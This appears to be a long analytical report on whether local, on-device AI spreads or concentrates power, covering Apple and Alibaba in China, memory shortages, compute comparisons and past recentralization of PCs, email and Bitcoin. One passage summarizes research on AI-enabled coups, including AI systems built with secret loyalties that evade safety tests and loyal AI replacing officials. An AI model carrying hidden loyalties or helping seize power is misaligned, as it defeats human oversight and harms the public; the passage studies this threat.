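Apple's original plan for China relied on software that Alibaba was building to run on Apple's devices and filter the output of Apple's own models, according to a February 2025 Bloomberg report described in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). The Chinese government could request changes through Alibaba, according to Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*. Under this plan, an iPhone with no connection could censor the answers it gave its owner without anyone learning what the owner had asked.

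The arrangement has changed since then. In August 2026, three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support (AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, 2026). It was unclear how work would be divided between that model and Alibaba's. On October 31, the two companies announced that iPhone users in China would be able to use Alibaba's Qwen through Siri, Apple's writing tools and the camera. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Apple will ask permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image, which suggests that Qwen will run on a server. The same release includes translation, proofreading and summaries of emails and notifications.

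China Daily's account doesn't mention Alibaba's filter, so whether Apple still uses it is uncertain. Some form of filtering is very likely, given the test AI services have to pass.

Developers have had a trial version since early November. As of December 2, the public release was still due later that month with iOS 27.3, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). 闫 (2026) explains in *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* that the Qwen features will be available on suitable iPhones bought in China, and on others whose location and Apple account are both set to China.

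Apple keeps considerable control over its AI model even when it runs on a user's phone. On March 31, a software fault made Apple Intelligence available to some iPhone owners in mainland China before regulators had approved it. Apple quickly withdrew it, and even people who had downloaded the model lost access, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Nobody could have withdrawn a copy of Qwen running in llama.cpp this way. A Mac owner in China can load an open-weight model from a USB stick without asking Apple or the regulator, although an iPhone owner has fewer ways to do so.

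### National system prompts

Most governments have less influence over Apple than China does, and few have companies that make phones or competitive models. GZERO Media's *The geopolitics of on-device AI* describes another way they could affect what local AI says. A government would write a short statement of its country's norms and values and give it to device makers in a standard format. Each device would add the statement for its current location to its system prompt, much as phones now set their clocks to the local time zone. Users could override it.

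GZERO Media raises this as a possibility, not a worked-out policy, and it has some appeal. A country with its own customs around family or religion currently gets whatever defaults developers in California or Hangzhou chose. A paragraph of text takes almost no effort to write, and if the government published it, citizens could read it and argue about it, which they can't do with billions of weights.

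But the proposal depends on the override. A government that wanted to censor could order manufacturers to remove it, and the system for delivering its instructions would already be on every phone. GZERO Media also describes the system prompt as invisible, so users might not know there was anything to override. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by displaying the text in the phone's settings, next to a switch for overriding it. People who run their own models could leave the statement out.

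A prompt would also have limited influence. Telling Qwen to be honest did not reliably undo its training, so a paragraph about national values might change a model's tone more than its account of history.

GZERO Media is more hopeful about commercial influence. It argues that a phone maker has already been paid for the device, so it gains little from keeping people talking to its chatbot, unlike a company that earns money from use. That argument fits Apple better than Google, which also earns money from advertising.

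### Where a local assistant looks things up

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so a local assistant often has to search the web. The search company then receives the query and decides which pages to return. Even an unbiased model will give a slanted answer if its sources are all on one side.

Few companies have an index (a searchable copy of the web) large enough for general use. Google and Microsoft have the largest English ones, and Baidu is the main Chinese provider. BGR reported that under Apple's 2025 plan for China, Baidu would have handled searches and the feature that identifies what the camera sees. When that feature appeared by mistake in March, it seemed to rely on Google's image search, which China blocks.

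Access to an index can also disappear. In August 2025, Microsoft closed the service through which developers bought Bing's raw search results and directed them to a product that supplies results to AI agents in its own cloud. Developers of local assistants could no longer buy the results for their own models to read. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share some of its index data with qualified competitors and to sell them search results. Google has appealed both that order and an EU order on search data. Even if both orders survive, they will mainly help companies large enough to run a search service.

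The browser company Brave and the small British search engine Mojeek have each built an independent search index and sell developers access to it. SearXNG, a free program that people can run themselves, sends each query to several search engines and combines the results, but it stops working well if those engines block it. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages, though turning them into a search engine takes far more storage and work than a household can manage.

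Much of the best material isn't freely available. OpenAI and Amazon pay news publishers for the right to use their articles, and an individual can't negotiate a license like that. A newspaper subscriber can still open an article and have a local model summarize it, which works well for one article but not for searching an archive.

People can look up reference material without relying on search companies. Kiwix, a free program, stores all of English Wikipedia, including pictures, on a laptop in roughly 100 GB, and a local model can search it offline. The copy becomes outdated, and Wikipedia's editors have biases too, but readers can see the sources and the arguments behind each article.

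Giving a model good sources can also make up for some of the censorship in its weights. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarize and translate nearly 2,000 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no sign of censorship. R1 did censor its answers to direct questions about the same subjects, so an owner may get a much better answer by giving it an article to work from than by relying on its weights.

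## Who makes the chips and who can buy them

All local models need hardware that only a few companies can make. The most important parts are a processor, which does the arithmetic, and a type of memory called DRAM, which holds the weights while the model runs. Phones and recent laptops usually combine several kinds of processor on one chip: a general-purpose CPU, a graphics processor (GPU) and often a neural processing unit (NPU), which does AI arithmetic using little power. Companies such as Qualcomm and Apple design processors but pay another company, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them.

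Market shares only partly support the idea that local AI offers a way around Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips in data centers. Local AI would offer one if many independent suppliers made the chips it runs on.

### Device chips and data-center chips

Phone chips have the most competition. Counterpoint Research puts MediaTek at 31% of shipments in the second quarter of 2026, Qualcomm at 23%, Apple at 19%, Unisoc at 13%, Samsung at 9% and Huawei's HiSilicon at 5%.

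Intel had 69.7% of the market for x86 PC processors, the type in most Windows machines, and AMD had 30.3%, according to *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026). In late 2025, 13.3% of all PC processors used designs from Arm, mainly in Apple's Macs and in Chromebooks, according to heise online's *Processors*.

Three companies make most of the memory. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT had about 9%.

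Contract manufacturing, in which factories make chips for other companies, is the most concentrated step. TSMC had a record 72.5% of this market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures include old and simple chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is probably higher, because only Samsung and Intel can make anything comparable.

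The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, allows a rough comparison with data centers.

| Part | Largest makers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processors | MediaTek 31%, Qualcomm 23%, Apple 19% | 0.21 |
| Memory (DRAM) | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% | 0.28 |
| Data-center AI chips | Nvidia, more than 60% | At least 0.36 |
| PC processors | Intel about 60%, AMD about 26% | About 0.45 |
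| Contract manufacturing | TSMC 72.5% | At least 0.53 |

The rows measure slightly different things, since analysts count phone chips by the unit, memory by revenue and data-center chips by computing capacity. Still, phone chips are clearly less concentrated than data-center chips, and PC chips are about as concentrated as data-center chips. Phones and data centers also depend on the same factories, because TSMC manufactures chips for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, AMD and Nvidia. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would interrupt the supply of both phone and data-center chips.

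The two markets differ much more in who owns the chips after the sale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The chips in phones and laptops belong to billions of people. MediaTek can't see what a phone's owner asks a local model, and it can't take the chip back or raise the price of using it. A concentrated chip industry is therefore a fairly small problem for people who already own a suitable device, though it matters more to those who haven't bought one yet.

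### How data centers made memory expensive

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures that 박 (2026) reports in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Bits shipped grew only about 4%, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices.

AI data centers use stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, next to their AI chips, but they have also begun to buy much more ordinary DRAM. Agents spend a lot of time running programs and using tools, which is work for CPUs, and each CPU in a server needs its own DRAM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figures for this change. AI data centers used to install four GPUs for every CPU, now install two, and are moving toward one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation and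 more than 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 GB.

As a result, revenue from the ordinary memory in PCs and servers rose sixfold in a year and revenue from the low-power memory in phones nearly fivefold, while revenue from high-bandwidth memory only doubled. The American cloud companies had already signed multi-year supply agreements. They then ordered more server memory, and Evertiq names these extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

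The average price of memory reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in a 16 GB laptop costs its manufacturer about $243, up from perhaps $60 a year earlier. The 7 GB needed for Qwen3-14B's weights would cost $106. The average includes the expensive stacked memory, so laptop makers may pay somewhat less.

Manufacturers responded by favoring the customers who paid most. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The three largest suppliers have been moving to more advanced production, and smaller Taiwanese companies have filled some of the gaps in older types of memory. One of them, Nanya, grew its revenue by 60% in one quarter. PC Gamer reports that Intel also moved some factory capacity from PC processors to server processors, which left it with fewer PC chips to sell.

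Competition from CXMT, a new memory maker, has not yet made memory cheap. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, but its gross margin was 89.5%, so production costs took up only about a tenth of its revenue. It had no need to undercut Samsung because buyers were competing for limited supply.

The cloud companies are paying these prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest of them will increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Memory and flash storage would take up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies invested in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and flash in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95.

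But cloud companies can spread that cost over millions of paying customers, and long-term contracts with price ceilings protect them from the worst increases. These ceilings now cover nearly half of the memory that suppliers sell, but someone buying a single laptop can't negotiate one.

The shortage probably won't end soon. Counterpoint expects prices to stay high through 2027, because most of the large new factories won't open until 2028. After earlier shortages, memory prices fell sharply once new factories opened, so hardware for local AI could become cheap again. Until then, people who want to run their own models are competing for memory with the companies they hope to depend on less.

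### Fewer cheap phones and PCs

In late 2025, Wccftech reported an estimate that the shortage could raise the cost of a phone's parts by as much as 25%. By the second quarter of 2026, worldwide phone shipments were 21% lower than a year earlier. Counterpoint Research blames the drop mainly on the cost of memory, along with manufacturers' caution about holding unsold stock. MediaTek and Qualcomm, whose chips go into most Android phones, each shipped over 30% fewer chips. Apple shipped slightly more, helped by strong sales of the iPhone 17 Pro.

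Counterpoint expects the cheapest phones to be affected most, because manufacturers can protect their profits by making fewer of them. This weakens the claim that on-device AI reaches everyone. The United Nations Development Programme's field worker with a weak connection has the most to gain from an offline assistant, but may no longer be able to find an affordable phone with enough memory. Meanwhile, people who can afford an iPhone 17 Pro get Apple's best on-device model.

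The effect on PCs has been less even. Desktop processor shipments were more than 20% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, but laptop chips sold well. TechRadar's *AMD quietly grabs record share in servers and laptops* links the desktop decline to the rising cost of memory and graphics cards. In the third quarter, laptop chip sales fell and Intel's desktop sales recovered. Overall, PC processor shipments were down 6.5% on the year, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026).

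Intel and AMD both expected their PC processor businesses to shrink by more than 20% in the fourth quarter, Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*. Server processor shipments kept growing and were 20% higher than a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

Manufacturers can also keep a phone's price down by giving it less memory. Separate Concerns offers the Pixel 11 Pro as an example, but it doesn't say how much memory that phone or the Pixel 10 Pro has, or cite Google's specifications, so this is weak evidence. Manufacturers do have an incentive, since cutting a phone's memory from 16 GB to 12 GB would save about $60 at the average price of memory. Most owners wouldn't notice the difference in ordinary apps, but it could limit which local models the phone can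 run.

Better software can partly make up for the memory shortage. Apple keeps most of its largest on-device model in flash storage instead of memory, and a model released next year may do as much with 4 GB of memory as this year's does with 8 GB. People also keep the memory in devices they already own. The shortage mainly slows the spread of local AI to new users, and people with little money will wait longest.

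### Buying AI hardware without using it

Manufacturers sell laptops with an NPU as "AI PCs". Intel made 56% of the processors for them in 2025, ahead of Apple and AMD, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026). Lilly reports that chips for AI PCs brought in two-thirds of Intel's PC chip revenue by the second quarter of 2026.

These figures are weak evidence of how many people want local AI. Somebody who replaces a broken laptop may get an NPU because most new models have one. Intel would count that purchase as an AI PC sale even if the buyer never opened an AI feature. As Mitchell (2026) points out in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, Intel has a commercial reason to present the PC as a place to run AI. The iPhone 17 Pro's success is equally hard to interpret, since people also buy it for the camera and the battery.

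The industry shipped 68.93 million x86 processors in the third quarter of 2026, including those for servers. That is nearly eight times the 8.9 million developers Ollama serves. Built-in features such as Apple's email summaries or Chrome's scam warnings probably have many more users than Ollama, some of whom don't realize that a model is running on their own device. Sales of AI-capable hardware are best understood as an upper limit on how many people could run a good model if they had a reason to.

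### Having some AI and having a lot of it

Even if everyone owned such a machine, each person would still have far less AI than a large company. This matters if power depends on how much AI people can run as well as on whether they have any.

Extra copies of a model are useful when they work as agents, but they were of little use when people used AI mostly to answer questions. A company that can run a million agents can have them read every regulation in the world, test a thousand product designs or contact every voter in a city. Someone with one agent on a laptop can do any of these things only very slowly.

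Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each H100 equivalent could run ten agents, a number used only for illustration, OpenAI could run 17 million at once. Even if they all used the same model as the agent on the laptop, OpenAI would have 17 million times as many agents.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme consequence of concentrated control over AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader.

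Davidson and colleagues also warn that the people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that safety tests fail to detect. They add that a few people in an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to systems better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

Local AI helps most against exclusive access, because published weights give many people capabilities that a small group might otherwise keep to itself. But open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and those that fit on a laptop are further behind. If AI were improving very quickly, even a few months could give a small group time to act before anyone else caught up.

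Publishing the weights also doesn't equalize how many copies of a model each person or company can run. If OpenAI released its best model tomorrow, everyone could have it, but OpenAI could still run far more copies than most people. A model on every citizen's phone wouldn't stop a president from replacing officials with loyal AI systems either. It might help people find out what was happening and organize against it, if the model itself had no hidden loyalties.

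Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no group has sole access. Courts, legislatures and rival companies would be more useful for this than individuals with laptops, because they have legal authority and the money to run many copies of a model.

### Adding up the world's devices

A defender of local AI could reply that billions of small machines add up to a lot of computing. On paper, they do.

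In May 2026, the world's AI data centers had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

There is no comparable count for consumer devices, so the figures here are assumptions: 1 billion phones that can each do 35 trillion operations a second, and 300 million PCs that can each do 45 trillion. These speeds are typical of what manufacturers advertise for recent NPUs.

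phones: 1 billion × 35 ÷ 2,000 = 17.5 million H100-equivalents

PCs: 300 million × 45 ÷ 2,000 = 6.75 million H100-equivalents

The total is about 24 million, slightly more than the figure for all AI data centers. Most of the public's capacity is unavailable in practice, though on paper it is half of the world's AI computing power.

An iPhone running a local model drew 9.5 watts in the Stanford tests, which would drain a 15-watt-hour phone battery in about 95 minutes. If owners could spare half an hour of computing a day on each phone and two hours on each PC, the devices would provide the equivalent of 0.9 million H100s running around the clock. That is less than 5% of the data centers' capacity and about half of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The total would rise to almost 7 million if every phone also worked through eight hours of charging each night, though phones slow down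 when they get hot.

Batching lets a data center serve many users each time it reads a model's weights from memory, which a device with one owner can't do. Running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, the phones and PCs could together produce at most 48 billion tokens a second, assuming 30 for each phone and 60 for each PC. An H100 reads memory at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so 20 million of them, each serving 64 users at a time, could in theory produce 2.1 trillion. That is about 45 times as many tokens from roughly the same arithmetic power. Real data centers gain less from batching, but they would still produce far more tokens than the phones and PCs.

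Together, the world's phones have plenty of memory, but each can spare only about 2 GB, so holding one copy of Kimi K3 at 4 bits would take 700 phones. For each token, every phone in turn would have to finish its part of the calculation and send the result to the next. If each step took a fiftieth of a second over the internet, one token would take 14 seconds and a 500-token answer nearly two hours, compared with seconds for the same model in a data center.

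Consumer devices also belong to more than a billion people, so even if volunteers solved the technical problems of pooling them, they would have to persuade owners one at a time. OpenAI's managers can quickly assign a million chips to one project.

None of this matters when people use their own devices for their own questions. A phone that summarizes its owner's email doesn't need to work with any other phone, and it needs to run the model for only a few seconds at a time.

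### How much AI is enough to defend yourself?

Most people don't want to match OpenAI. They want to avoid being cheated, manipulated or ignored, and that may take much less computing.

Suppose a company that owns 10,000 apartments uses AI to write a rent increase letter to every tenant. Each tenant has to check only one letter, and may need only a local model that can compare it with the lease and a copy of the local housing law. The company needs its larger capacity to write all 10,000 letters, so that capacity gives it no advantage over any particular tenant.

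The same is true of reading an insurance policy, appealing a benefits decision or spotting a fake message from a bank. Extra computing stops helping once each of these tasks is done well. Siegler expects Apple's on-device agents to be enough for what most people want, while a minority of heavy users keep paying for Claude and ChatGPT.

This reply depends on the local model being good enough for the task. Tenants who get confident but wrong legal advice might have done better without it. The reply also assumes that the company treats all its tenants alike. If the company singled out one tenant in a lawsuit, it could have a thousand agents search for weaknesses in that tenant's case, and a model on one laptop could not keep up.

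Capacity matters even more where the result depends on outperforming others. A trader with a good local model still loses money to a firm whose model is faster and better informed. In computer security, an attacker with thousands of agents can try thousands of ways into a small business's network and needs only one to work. The business can protect itself partly by installing updates, which takes little computing, but it may need outside help to find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

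Individual defense doesn't protect shared institutions either. Even if every voter had an honest assistant, a small group with a huge AI workforce might still take control of the army. Preventing that is a job for organizations that have a lot of computing power themselves.

A labor union, a newspaper or a city government can rent data-center machines for a week, rather than buy them, and run an open-weight model on them. They would depend on a hosting company for that week, but could choose among several. They could also run hundreds of agents instead of one.

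That option works only if there is capacity left to rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI's 1.7 million would be about 11%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's is probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. If OpenAI and the world kept up those rates for two more years, OpenAI's share would reach 20%.

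## Personal computers, email and Bitcoin mining

Ahn's comparison of AI to the personal computer leaves out what happened after people got computing power on their own desks. By about 1990, one company supplied the operating system for more than 90% of PCs of the most common kind. Email and Bitcoin mining also began with control spread among many people, and both now depend heavily on a few companies. The causes differed, and some threaten local AI much more than others.

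### How IBM lost control of the PC

IBM was the leading maker of mainframes when it launched its first PC in 1981. To get the machine to market quickly, it used a processor from Intel and an operating system, MS-DOS, from Microsoft. Competitors could buy both, but not IBM's BIOS, a small built-in program that other software relied on. Compaq therefore wrote its own version that did the same job. Programs for the IBM PC then ran on a Compaq too, so customers could pick whichever machine was better or cheaper.

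Estimates of how much market share IBM lost vary. According to TechRadar's *A comprehensive history of the PC*, its share fell from 76% in 1983 to 26% in 1986. ITBusiness.ca puts IBM's 1986 share at almost 45% and Compaq's at 16.5%. The two sources may have counted different kinds of computer, but by either estimate IBM had less than half the market five years after its first PC.

In 1987 IBM introduced a new design, the PS/2, that competitors couldn't freely copy. They kept improving the old design without IBM, and by 1994 IBM was no longer the largest seller of PCs.

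But all these machines needed a processor that understood Intel's instructions and an operating system that ran the same programs. Microsoft had kept the right to sell MS-DOS to other manufacturers, so every new maker of IBM-compatible PCs was a potential customer. The competition that weakened IBM therefore strengthened Microsoft and Intel. Intel's hold on its market was less complete than Microsoft's because AMD also made compatible processors, but Intel still sells about 70% of those used in PCs.

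### Why Windows was so hard to replace

In the antitrust case United States v. Microsoft, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 1999 that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90% every year for a decade (*Court's Findings of Fact*). That share had recently reached at least 95%, and would still have been well above 80% with Apple's computers included.

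The court attributed this to what it called the applications barrier to entry. People chose Windows because it ran the programs they wanted, or might want later. Developers wrote for Windows first because it had the most users. A new operating system needed programs to attract users, but it also needed users before developers would write those programs. Many developers might have written for it if they had known others would, but few wanted to go first.

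IBM tried to break the cycle with its own operating system, OS/2 Warp. It spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers and imitate parts of Windows. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market, while Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM stopped courting developers in 1996. Apple's system had more than 12,000 programs, but the court thought even that was too few for it to be a real alternative for most people.

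The monopoly finding depends heavily on this barrier. The Cato Institute points out that without such a barrier, a company that raised its prices would lose customers to new competitors. A competitor probably didn't need 70,000 programs, since nobody uses more than a tiny fraction of them. But buyers couldn't know which ones they would need in five years, and OS/2's failure suggests that a few thousand weren't enough to reassure them. In 2001, an appeals court upheld the finding of monopoly power but overturned an order to break up the company.

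Microsoft also benefited because most people got Windows already installed on their computer, as a small part of the total price. If Windows cost $50 on a $1,000 PC, doubling its price would make the computer only 5% more expensive, and few people would buy a different kind of computer to avoid that.

The court saw one possible way around the barrier, which was to use programs that ran on remote servers and needed only a browser. It expected this to take years. People eventually moved much of their email and document editing to the web, which made their choice of operating system matter less. So Microsoft's position weakened partly because people went back to running programs on other companies' computers.

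PC owners kept a good deal of control even at the height of Microsoft's power. Windows users could work offline, keep their files at home and install programs without asking Microsoft, and new versions of Windows usually ran their old programs. The court compared PCs with network computers, simple machines that relied on a server for storage and most processing. Owners of network computers had to accept "long-term dependency upon the owner of a remote server" for things that PC owners controlled.

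### Who runs the world's email

Nobody owns email, and anyone can run a server that follows its rules, which date from 1981 (Seijsener, 2025, *From Diversity to Dominance*). The owner of a domain name, such as example.org, publishes a record of where other servers should deliver its mail, which may be a machine in the owner's office or one that belongs to Google.

Researchers can count these public records, but the names in them can mislead. The record for gsipartners.com named a server at the company's own domain, although Google ran the machine. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) therefore also checked the greetings and security certificates that mail servers send when another computer connects. Across 93,538 popular domains, the five largest companies' combined share rose from 40.1% in 2017 to 49.0% in 2021, while the share of domains that ran their own server fell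 from 11.7% to 7.9%.

Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* gives figures for July 18, 2026, from a larger set of popular domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* covers domains of every size.

| Count | Domains | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 93,538 popular | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
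| *State of Email DNS 2026* | 30.3 million of all sizes | 12.0% | 9.6% | No comparable figure |

The rows don't form a trend. Google and Microsoft together had 39.3% in 2021 and 38.6% in 2026, but the lists of domains and the methods differ. Berezin identifies providers mainly by the names in the records, so some domains counted as running their own server actually use an outside company. The change within each study is better evidence. By Berezin's method, 44.6% of domains ran their own server in 2016, twice the share in 2026, though the 2016 list was somewhat different.

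Email for small organizations is less concentrated than commonly thought. Google and Microsoft together handle email for about 22% of the 30.3 million domains, or 26% including those that buy Microsoft's service through the web host GoDaddy. Seijsener found that the largest provider for domains in each of five European countries was a local company, but that the top five providers' combined share had risen in every country, to between 29.1% in Slovakia and 70.1% in Estonia.

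Personal email is probably much more concentrated than domain counts show, because gmail.com counts as one domain however many people have an address there. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) reports 10.88 billion visits a month to Gmail's website and 2.19 billion to Microsoft's live.com. These figures measure visits rather than mailboxes and leave out people who read their mail in an app, but they are a better guide to individuals' habits than domain counts.

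### Why running a mail server became so hard

A mail server has to accept messages from strangers, many of whom send spam. To sort the messages, it checks each sender's identity and past behavior.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* list the requirements Gmail has applied since February 2024. A server must prove that it is allowed to send mail for its domain, use an encrypted connection and have an internet address that matches its name. Recipients should report fewer than 0.3% of its messages as spam. A single complaint would put someone who sends 300 messages over that limit, although Google may not apply it so strictly to such small senders. If several senders share an internet address, spam from one can hurt mail delivery for all of them.

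These rules protect Gmail users, and most of the rules are reasonable. They also favor large providers, which have the staff to comply and enough mail volume to build a reputation.

*After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) describes the result for one independent mail server. Fenollosa began running it at home in 1999, but moved it to a rented machine after other servers came to reject mail from home connections. The server had sent no spam in ten years and passed the standard technical checks, but its messages still weren't delivered reliably. Some providers deleted them without telling the sender or the recipient.

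Fenollosa accuses the large companies of using spam as an excuse to shut out competitors. The evidence shows only that their filters had this effect, and Fenollosa partly withdraws the accusation in a footnote. Some people still run mail servers for their families, including a reader who told Berezin that Google usually marked their mail as spam.

Fenollosa proposes modest remedies. A ban would last ten minutes after the first offense and get longer with each repeat. Blocked servers would get a daily notice, and honest owners could appeal, perhaps for a fee. These changes would make independent email more practical without anyone having to accept more spam, but the companies that would have to adopt them have little to gain.

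Moxie's argument that people don't want to run servers therefore explains only part of what happened, since Fenollosa wanted to run one. Moxie also blames how slowly open standards change. Changing email takes agreement among thousands of independent organizations, and after more than 30 years it still lacked end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp introduced it for all its users within a year, because one company could change every copy of the app.

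Email users can still switch providers, an option WhatsApp users lack. When Fenollosa stopped hosting his own email, the new provider took over delivery for the same domain, so his address didn't change. Anyone who owns a domain can move it again if the provider raises its prices or starts losing mail. People with a gmail.com address can write to users of any other provider, but they can't keep the address if they leave Gmail.

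### Why Bitcoin miners joined pools

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, records payments in a public ledger that no bank maintains. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of payments, or block, by guessing the answer to a puzzle. One of them succeeds about every ten minutes and receives new bitcoins and fees. The system is safe only while nobody controls more than half of the guessing power, because a miner with a majority could rewrite recent payments.

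People first mined Bitcoin on ordinary home computers. Graphics cards soon proved much faster, and from 2013 companies sold chips built only for mining, after which a home computer had almost no chance of winning the reward for a new block.

Even a specialized machine rarely wins by itself. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put the network's speed at about 960 quintillion guesses a second around early October 2026. Suppose one machine makes 200 trillion:

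average wait = (960 quintillion ÷ 200 trillion) × 10 minutes ≈ 91 years

In a pool, thousands of miners combine their guesses and divide the rewards according to the work each did. The owner of this machine would get about $8 a day instead of waiting most of a century, on average, for a prize of roughly $270,000. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) describes pools as a kind of mutual insurance. But the company that runs a pool normally decides which payments go into its blocks.

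Pools make a miner's income depend less on luck, but they don't lower the cost of electricity. If the machine draws 3.5 kilowatts, a typical figure for that speed, running it all day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $12.60, so its owner loses more than $4 a day. At 5 cents, the electricity costs $4.20 and the machine makes a profit. Operators with cheap power buy more machines, which reduces everyone else's share of the rewards.

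Makarov and Schoar traced payments from most of the 20 largest pools to the miners behind them. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. Concentration varied with the price of bitcoin, because small miners entered when the price was high and left when it fell. In early 2018, after a sharp rise in the price, it took as many as 250 miners to make up half of capacity, but by the end of 2020 it took fewer than 50. Real concentration may have been higher, because the researchers couldn't always tell when several accounts belonged to the same owner.

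Pools are even more concentrated. In the Hashrate Index figures, Foundry had 26.59% of the market, AntPool 21.03%, F2Pool 16.37%, ViaBTC 9.82% and SpiderPool 7.04%, or about 81% together. Some of the smaller pools may not be independent. According to b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), several appeared to be passing on AntPool's work under their own names. If the suspected pools were still doing this in October 2026, AntPool's real share was about 32%, and AntPool and Foundry together had about 58%.

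This didn't happen steadily. In May 2017 the two largest pools had less than 30% of all mining power between them, the lowest level since pools took over mining. Three years earlier, the blog Freedom to Tinker (2014) reported that one pool, GHash, seemed to hold more than half. GHash no longer appears on Hashrate Index's list.

Miners own their machines and can switch them to another pool, so a pool has less power over them than its share of mining suggests. They may also regain some control over which payments go into a block. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* reports that in May 2026, companies with about 75% of the network's computing power joined a working group on a system that lets miners choose the payments. Only two pools were using it by mid-2026.

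People can hold and send bitcoins without owning mining equipment, and many have a company do both for them. By the end of 2020, exchanges and similar businesses held about a third of all bitcoins in circulation, according to Makarov and Schoar.

### Linux stayed in many hands

Recentralization is not inevitable, despite these three examples. Linux, a free operating system, took a different course. In 1999 the District Court counted 10 to 15 million users, most of whom ran it on servers. The court doubted that volunteers could write enough programs to challenge Windows.

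It was right about home computers, where Linux is still uncommon. But Linux became the usual operating system for servers, and all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have used it since 2017. No company owns Linux. Competing firms pay engineers to improve the shared code, and anyone who distributes an altered version of its core must supply the source code.

Users have shown that they can leave a supplier. In December 2020 Red Hat, which IBM had bought the year before, announced that it would end support for CentOS, a free version of Linux that many organizations relied on. By the following summer, other developers had released two replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux. Users could switch fairly easily because the replacements ran the same programs.

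Linux succeeded on servers, where the barriers were lowest. Companies that ran servers already employed people who could maintain them, and they needed a few dependable programs rather than 70,000 varied ones.

Android uses the core of Linux, but Google controls much of what phone owners see and use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out huge numbers of Linux servers, so Linux being free didn't spread ownership of the machines. And llama.cpp's license, unlike Linux's, lets a company release an improved version without sharing its code.

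### Which of these pressures apply to local AI

| What drew control back | Where it happened | Pressure on local AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users need what other users have | Windows, email | Weak for the model, stronger for the apps around it |
| Somebody must do the upkeep | Email | Moderate |
| Strangers' machines need a good reputation | Email | None for answers, possibly strong for agents |
| Income depends on luck | Bitcoin mining | None |
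| Large operators have lower costs | Bitcoin mining | Weak for light use, strong for heavy use |
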